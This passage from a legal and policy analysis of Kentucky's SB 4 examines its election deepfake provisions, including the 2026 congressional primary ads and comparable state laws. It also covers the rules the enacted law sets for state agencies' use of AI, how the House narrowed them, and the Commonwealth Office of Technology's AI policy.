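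Oddly, an independent group can avoid the law by stating openly how it wants people to vote, even though the fake is equally deceptive either way. Coordinated advertising has a similar problem. If a supporter makes the video with the rival's campaign and gives the campaign the advertising for free, that gift can count as a contribution once it is worth more than $200. Read literally, the exclusion then covers the video. A judge might read it more narrowly, since it is hard to see why legislators would want to exempt a fake that a campaign helped to plan. But the wording gives the sponsor a good argument, and the gap that Williams complained about in 2024 remains largely open.

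Another difficulty is that the definition of synthetic media requires "generative adversarial network techniques", but many newer video generators use diffusion models. In the ordinary technical sense, a generative adversarial network is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one to produce fakes and the other to tell them from real examples. This was the standard way to make deepfakes in the late 2010s. Diffusion models start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears.

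SB 4's own definition is much looser, covering any machine learning model that creates new data with neural networks and makes "more accurate predictions". That could include a diffusion model, and courts usually follow a statute's own definitions. The sponsor would answer that the word "adversarial" must be given some meaning, and that legislators deliberately deleted "or other digital technology". The deleted words would have settled the question in the candidate's favor. They would also have covered ordinary editing, such as splicing two speeches together, which the enacted law seems to leave out.

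The law's definition may not cover a video that AI generated from scratch. It refers to a recording that someone has "intentionally manipulated", and it compares the impression the fake gives with that of the "unaltered, original version". If the bribery scene never had an original, the sponsor could argue that the definition doesn't fit. A judge may well reject this argument because it would exclude many of the most deceptive fakes, but the candidate would have to spend time rebutting it.

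A candidate who sues over a deepfake must do so in the circuit court of her home county and prove the use of synthetic media by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. She has little time, but the law only encourages judges to act quickly and sets no deadline. The judge can also make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, which helps a candidate with a strong case but may discourage one who cannot prove how the video was made.

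### The 2026 primary and a change to the law

Two prominent deepfakes appeared in the spring of 2026 during the Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th Congressional District. Congressman Thomas Massie was running against Ed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL whom President Trump had endorsed. An ad from MAGA KY PAC showed Massie holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen and checking into a hotel with them. An ad from Kentucky 4th PAC, which supported Massie, showed Gallrein running away from a battlefield. WKU Public Radio reported that both groups were independent of the campaigns.

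The Massie ad carried a notice in white letters at the bottom that it was satirical and made with AI. If a judge found that notice clear and conspicuous, Massie would have no case under SB 4. He called the ad "an insult to older voters who don't know that AI exists", which points to a weakness of any disclosure rule, since a label helps only viewers who notice and understand it. The Gallrein ad had no apparent disclosure.

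A spokesperson for Attorney General Russell Coleman said the campaigns could "file a civil complaint with their circuit court", but it is doubtful that this would have worked. An electioneering communication must refer to a candidate for "state, county, city, or district office", which may not include Congress. A congressional seat represents a district, but Kentucky's campaign finance law defines a candidate as someone seeking a nonfederal office. A judge would not have to apply that definition to deepfakes, because it is in a different chapter of the statutes, though it suggests how legislators normally use the word "candidate".

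Both camps criticized the ads, but WKU Public Radio reported no lawsuit from either. Gallrein won the primary. Kentucky 4th PAC had spent nearly $6.7 million on ads attacking him, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Pop-Up PAC Targeting Kentucky Primary Violated Federal Reporting Rules* (2026). The center's complaint to the Federal Election Commission was about a missing financial report, not the use of AI. It is unclear whether any candidate for state or local office used SB 4's deepfake provisions before the November 2026 elections.

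A long tax bill, the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 757* (2026), made one small change to the deepfake provisions. SB 4 generally protects broadcasters, websites and other media that carry a deepfake, but they can be liable if they turn someone's message into a deepfake themselves. Since 15 July 2026, that liability has required an "intent to deceive or mislead", according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *Action against use of synthetic media in electioneering communication*. A candidate suing the sponsor of a deepfake still does not have to prove such intent.

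### Similar laws in court

By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Most of these laws require a disclaimer, and some ban certain deepfakes outright. Kentucky's law is milder than either because it requires no label until a candidate has sued and won.

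That may help the law survive a constitutional challenge, but does not guarantee it. A federal court ruled against California's election deepfake law in 2024, objecting to its disclosure requirements as well as its limits on content. In testimony to Kentucky lawmakers in January 2026, John Coleman (2026) of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, acknowledged that the decision did not bind Kentucky but called its reasoning a "useful preview". He also cited Supreme Court decisions protecting anonymous speech and the right not to speak, both of which could matter when a judge orders someone to add words to a political message.

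Kentucky could reply that its judges would act case by case, after strong proof that a particular video was fake. An order that corrects a proven deception is easier to defend than a rule requiring labels on everything made with AI. The Senate version would have been much harder to defend because it let a judge ban the video. Williams's objection and the House's response to it probably improved the law's chances on this point.

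State and Federal Communications (2026) reported in March that a federal court had also struck down Hawaii's law, but states have continued to pass such laws. The same month, Vermont's legislature approved a bill requiring disclosures on deceptive fakes within 90 days of an election, a window twice as long as Kentucky's.

Montana's law on election deepfakes has stronger enforcement provisions than SB 4. A candidate there can ask a judge to stop the distribution of an unlabeled deepfake, and the state's commissioner of political practices can investigate complaints and impose fines of up to $500 for a first violation. Repeated violations can lead to up to two years in prison, according to the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Kiowa County Press reported on a lawsuit over the Montana law in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit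 over Montana AI law*. SB 4 gives no Kentucky official a comparable power to investigate or fine, and it would not cover such mailers because the House limited it to audio and video that reach voters electronically.

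## What accountability and transparency require in the enacted law

Sections 1 to 3 of SB 4 contain the rules for state agencies. The House kept the requirements a citizen would notice, such as disclaimers and a way to appeal, but cut most of the steps an agency would have had to take before using a system. The Commonwealth Office of Technology (COT) has since restored some of those steps through its own policy, which also bans high-risk AI systems. Neither version of the bill included such a ban.

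### Who must follow the rules

Under the enacted law, the AI Governance Committee governs the use of AI by "state departments, state agencies, and state administrative bodies", which leaves out cities and counties. The Senate version had defined a deployer as any "department, agency, and administrative body", which might have included local ones, and the House added the word "state".

It is less clear whether COT's AI standards cover universities and separately elected officials. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Roles, duties, and permissible activities for Commonwealth Office of Technology* lists bodies whose technology COT does not run, including agencies led by a statewide elected official, the nine public institutions of higher education, the retirement systems and the lottery. This list limits COT's role in running infrastructure but not its role in setting AI standards. COT's own policy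 applies to all executive branch agencies and to other bodies that use infrastructure or services COT manages. That seems to include the Attorney General's office, but a university that runs its own systems may be outside it.

Legislators left much of the detail to COT, including who sits on the committee and how often it meets. Sections 1 to 3 set no penalty for agencies that break the rules and give citizens no new right to sue, so enforcement depends largely on COT and the agencies themselves.

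### What agencies must tell the public

An agency must post a "clear and conspicuous disclaimer" when it uses AI to make a decision about a citizen or business, to produce information that the public can see, or in any process "to inform a decision or create an output". Read literally, the last phrase covers an employee who runs an internal memo through Grammarly. The duty does not depend on how risky the use is, and if agencies attach a notice to everything, people will learn little from the notices about the uses that matter.

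When an AI system makes a decision about a citizen, the agency must also explain how it used AI and how far people checked the result. If the decision is consequential, the agency must offer individuals a way to appeal. Businesses get the disclaimer, but the appeal clause mentions only individuals. The law does not specify who hears an appeal, how quickly, or whether that person may use the same software. Unemployment insurance and many other programs already have their own appeals, so the clause matters most where no such process exists.

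If an outside company supplied the AI, the disclaimer must include information about how the product works. The law gives the example of a system card, a document in which a developer describes a system and its limits. The House added an exemption for trade secrets, for "confidential or proprietary information about the design or use" of a system, and for anything that would create a security risk. Companies have good reasons to want this protection, but the wording is broad, and the law has no rule for who decides whether information is proprietary.

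### How COT must oversee the systems

The committee's policy standards must follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. An organization that follows the standard makes named people responsible for AI, writes policies, assesses risks and effects on people, monitors its systems, and corrects problems. Outside auditors can certify that it does these things, but SB 4 does not require certification. The standard does not test whether a particular program is accurate or fair.

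The committee must also keep a registry of the state's generative and high-risk AI systems, and develop an approval process that records each application, the intended use and the reasons for the decision. The registry would give Kentucky the inventory it lacked in 2024. The law requires COT to send the registry to legislators in an annual report, but does not require COT to publish it.

The committee's procedures must require people to review AI results and step in where necessary, depending on the use and the risk. The procedures must also ensure that systems are "explainable" and that complete documentation is available for inspection. COT's executive director must document how a system will avoid unlawful discrimination, how it will benefit citizens, how much human oversight it needs, and how the state will manage its risks and data. COT must also limit AI systems to the data they need,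 set a timeframe for keeping that data, and train employees.

Under the strictest rule, an agency may not use a high-risk system to make a consequential decision without a risk management policy. The policy must name the people responsible and "identify, mitigate, and document" possible bias. It can follow ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework, such as NIST's, and must take account of the agency's size, the system's purpose and the sensitivity of the data.

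### What the House removed

The table compares these duties with the Senate version, as the Kentucky General Assembly recorded it on 28 February.

| | Senate version | House substitute (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | COT approves or rejects each request | The committee develops an approval process |
| Justification | The agency shows that AI is the best solution | COT documents the benefit to citizens |
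| Unexplainable AI | A ban in state decisions | No ban, but systems must be explainable |
| Impact assessment | Before first use and within 90 days of a major update | None |
| Human checks | Validation of every outcome | Review that depends on use and risk |
| Outside vendors | Detailed review of tests, audits and contracts | No detailed review |
| Public information on vendors' products | Datasets, biases and warranties | How the system works |
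| Trade secrets | No exemption | Exemption from disclosure |
| Deadline for regulations | 1 July 2025 | 1 December 2025 |

Both versions of the bill required the committee to develop an approval process. The Senate version also required COT's executive director to rule on every request, but the House deleted that requirement. Under an older part of the statute, the director can still refuse to let an agency start a large or complex technology project.

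Some of the deleted rules would have been hard to follow. One would have required people to validate every result from a generative or high-risk system "for bias, unintended consequences, and correctness". An employee can check whether one answer is correct, but bias usually shows up only across many cases. The ban on unexplainable AI would also have been hard to apply because the bill did not define the term. Developers cannot fully trace how a large neural network reaches a result, so a strict reading could have kept most modern AI out of state decisions.

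The loss of impact assessments is more serious. They would have required an agency to record a system's purpose, data, known limitations and safeguards before the system affected anyone. The law's risk management policy covers some of this, but an agency could write one general policy for several systems. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for assessments of an AI system's effects, so the committee could bring back a similar duty through its standards.

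The House also changed two definitions, widening the law's reach with one and probably narrowing it with the other. The Senate version excluded any system that performed a "procedural task" from the high-risk category, and the House limited this exclusion to a "narrow procedural task". An agency might have been able to claim the first exclusion for a program that rejects applications for missing a deadline, but would find it harder to claim the second. The House also changed the definition of a consequential decision from one with a "material, significant, or legal effect" to one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect", which is probably narrower.

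In its official summary, the Kentucky General Assembly said the House substitute would "retain original provisions", add and revise definitions, protect trade secrets and make technical changes. The summary does not mention any of the removals. "Retain original provisions" seems to be a standard drafting phrase, since the summary of Williams's amendment begins the same way before listing what he wanted to delete. The phrase is accurate in that every subject the bill covered survived in some form, but a legislator who relied on the summary would not have known that the House had dropped the impact assessments or the ban on unexplainable AI.

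The list of uses that require a disclaimer is the same in the Senate version and the final law, though the summaries can give the impression that it was narrowed. The summary of the original bill describes disclosure of "any use" of AI, while the summary of the enacted law describes disclosure "in certain circumstances".

It is unclear who asked for the changes to the agency rules, because the official record lists no sponsor for the substitute and no reasons for it. Some of the changes suited vendors, who gained protection for their secrets, and COT, which had warned in 2024 that listing some AI uses could be a security risk. That does not show that either requested them. The House also kept the requirement that COT write its AI rules as formal regulations, which COT had opposed.

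Even after these cuts, Byte Back AI, a legal newsletter, called SB 4 perhaps the strongest law in the country on a state's own use of AI, and noted that it borrows concepts from Colorado's AI Act and from laws on government AI in Vermont and Connecticut. The praise is reasonable for the range of subjects SB 4 covers, since few laws combine a registry, disclaimers, appeals and risk management. It is less convincing as a judgment of how much the law requires of agencies, because many of its duties are instructions to COT to write rules. The House also removed impact assessments, one of the stronger ideas the bill had shared with Colorado's law, which as passed in 2024 required them for high-risk systems.

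### A denied benefit under both versions

Suppose the state's unemployment insurance office buys a program that scores claims for signs of fraud, and an official denies one man's claim mainly because it scored high. The denial is a consequential decision and the program was a substantial factor in it, so the program is high-risk under both versions.

Under the Senate version, the office would first have had to compare the program with other ways of catching fraud and show that it was the best. It would have had to state that the program makes recommendations and the official makes the decision. COT would have reviewed the vendor's test results for bias and then approved or rejected the request. The office would have completed an impact assessment, and it could not have used the program if nobody could explain the scores. Finally, someone would have had to validate the result in this man's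 case.

Under the enacted law, the office must have a risk management policy, and COT must document how the program will avoid unlawful discrimination. The other safeguards depend on rules that the committee writes. The committee could require COT to approve every fraud program and require a full human review of every high score, or it could require much less.

Under either version, the office must tell the man that it used AI, explain how, describe the official's part in the decision, and offer him an appeal. The Senate version would also have entitled him to a description of the program's known biases. If the program often flagged seasonal work as fraud by mistake, that description could have helped him win his appeal. Under the enacted law, he may have to discover the problem himself.

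Under the Senate version, agencies would therefore have been more likely to catch a faulty program before it harmed anyone, provided they took the assessments seriously. The enacted law relies more on people to challenge a decision after they have lost a benefit.

### References to deleted steps

The House changed the bill without fully updating the rules for COT's annual report. The report must list applications to use AI, with COT's reasons for approving or rejecting them "in compliance with subsection (5)(c)". In the Senate version, that paragraph required the executive director to rule on each request. In the enacted law, it covers how much human oversight a system needs.

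The report must also list outside developers and contractors "submitted for review in compliance with subsection (5)", but that subsection no longer requires agencies to submit anyone. The reference was already wrong in the Senate version, which put vendor review in subsection (7). The House corrected one such reference by removing a citation to a deleted paragraph about the registry, but it missed these two.

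The first error is probably harmless, since COT can report decisions made under whatever process the committee develops. The second could leave a gap in reporting. Agencies are still "subject to review" of their generative and high-risk systems, but no rule requires them to submit vendors, so COT could argue that it has none to report.

### COT's policy and the missing regulations

Kentucky Senate Republicans reported that COT expected the AI Governance Committee to first meet in July 2025. COT's AI policy, *CIO-126* (2025), took effect on 6 October, more than ten months after the date Day had given the first task force.

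The policy's first rule is that "State agencies may not use high-risk artificial intelligence systems." It would therefore bar the fraud program in the example unless COT granted the office an exception. This is stricter than SB 4, which requires COT to write guidelines for "integrating" high-risk systems and so implies that agencies will use some. A ban is a cautious start, and it spares COT from judging difficult systems one by one. But it also rules out uses that might help people, such as a program that finds claims an official has wrongly denied.

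The ban's effect depends on how agencies classify their tools. The policy lets an AI tool supply information for a decision as long as a person reviews any consequential decision. But a tool that supplies enough of it becomes a substantial factor, which makes the tool high-risk. An agency that wants to keep a tool therefore has a reason to describe the tool's role as minor.

For generative AI, the policy restores much of the human review that the House removed. Employees must review every response before acting on it or sharing it. They may not use a response word for word, treat it as their only source, or rely on it for a final decision. A chatbot that writes its own replies to the public could hardly meet these rules, because nobody reads the replies before they go out. The rules would be easier to meet with a chatbot that gives prewritten answers.

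Vendors must disclose every use of generative AI in their bids and contracts. This is a weaker check than the Senate version's review of vendors' tests and audits, but agencies still learn what they are buying.

In other places the policy requires less than the law. It requires an appeal process only for consequential decisions that involved generative AI, while SB 4 covers those involving any AI. If a decision involved a fraud score from an ordinary statistical model, the policy would not require an appeal process, but the agency would still owe the claimant an appeal under the statute. The policy also cites NIST's framework but does not mention ISO/IEC 42001. This is not necessarily a violation, because the law requires the committee to follow the ISO standard, and the policy is COT's.

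Agencies are responsible for enforcing the policy, and employees who break it can lose their jobs. At least one cabinet has added its own rule. In May 2026 Personnel Secretary Mary Elizabeth Bailey barred agencies from using AI to review job applications, screen candidates or choose whom to hire, citing the risk of discriminatory bias. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Resource Tasks* (Bailey, 2026) still allows staff to draft job postings and sample interview questions with AI. The memo covers hiring decisions, which may fall outside SB 4's definition of a consequential decision because that definition refers to services, cost and terms.

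On 13 November, just over five weeks after the policy took effect, the 2025 AI Task Force recommended that the General Assembly "consider changes to the AI acceptable use policy for all state agencies". *Report of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (Bledsoe and Bray, 2025) does not explain which changes members had in mind or whether they thought the policy too strict or too loose. The task force also suggested making AI part of the work of existing legislative committees, which would give COT's reports a more regular audience. It also recommended helping state agencies and research universities share Medicaid data to study how to prevent disease.

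The Commonwealth Office of Technology (COT) still had the policy on its website in April 2026, according to its *Policies* page. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee* shows that the legislature had not amended the main section on agencies' use of AI by May. A March 2026 amendment to the statute on COT's powers made the office responsible for the state's communications network but did not change its AI duties.

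It is less certain whether COT has issued the regulations that SB 4 required by 1 December 2025. In November 2026, the Kentucky General Assembly's *Proposed Regulations* listed none from COT on AI. That list covers only pending regulations, so COT could have finished its regulations earlier. But Bailey's memo referred agencies to the policy and mentioned no AI regulation, which suggests there was none in May. This matters because a regulation, unlike a policy, must go through public comment and legislative review.

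COT's first annual report was due on the same day as the regulations, and the second on 1 December 2026. Neither appears to be public, although COT may have sent them to legislators, as the law requires. Until the reports or the registry are public, Kentuckians cannot easily check which AI systems the state uses or whether COT has rejected any.
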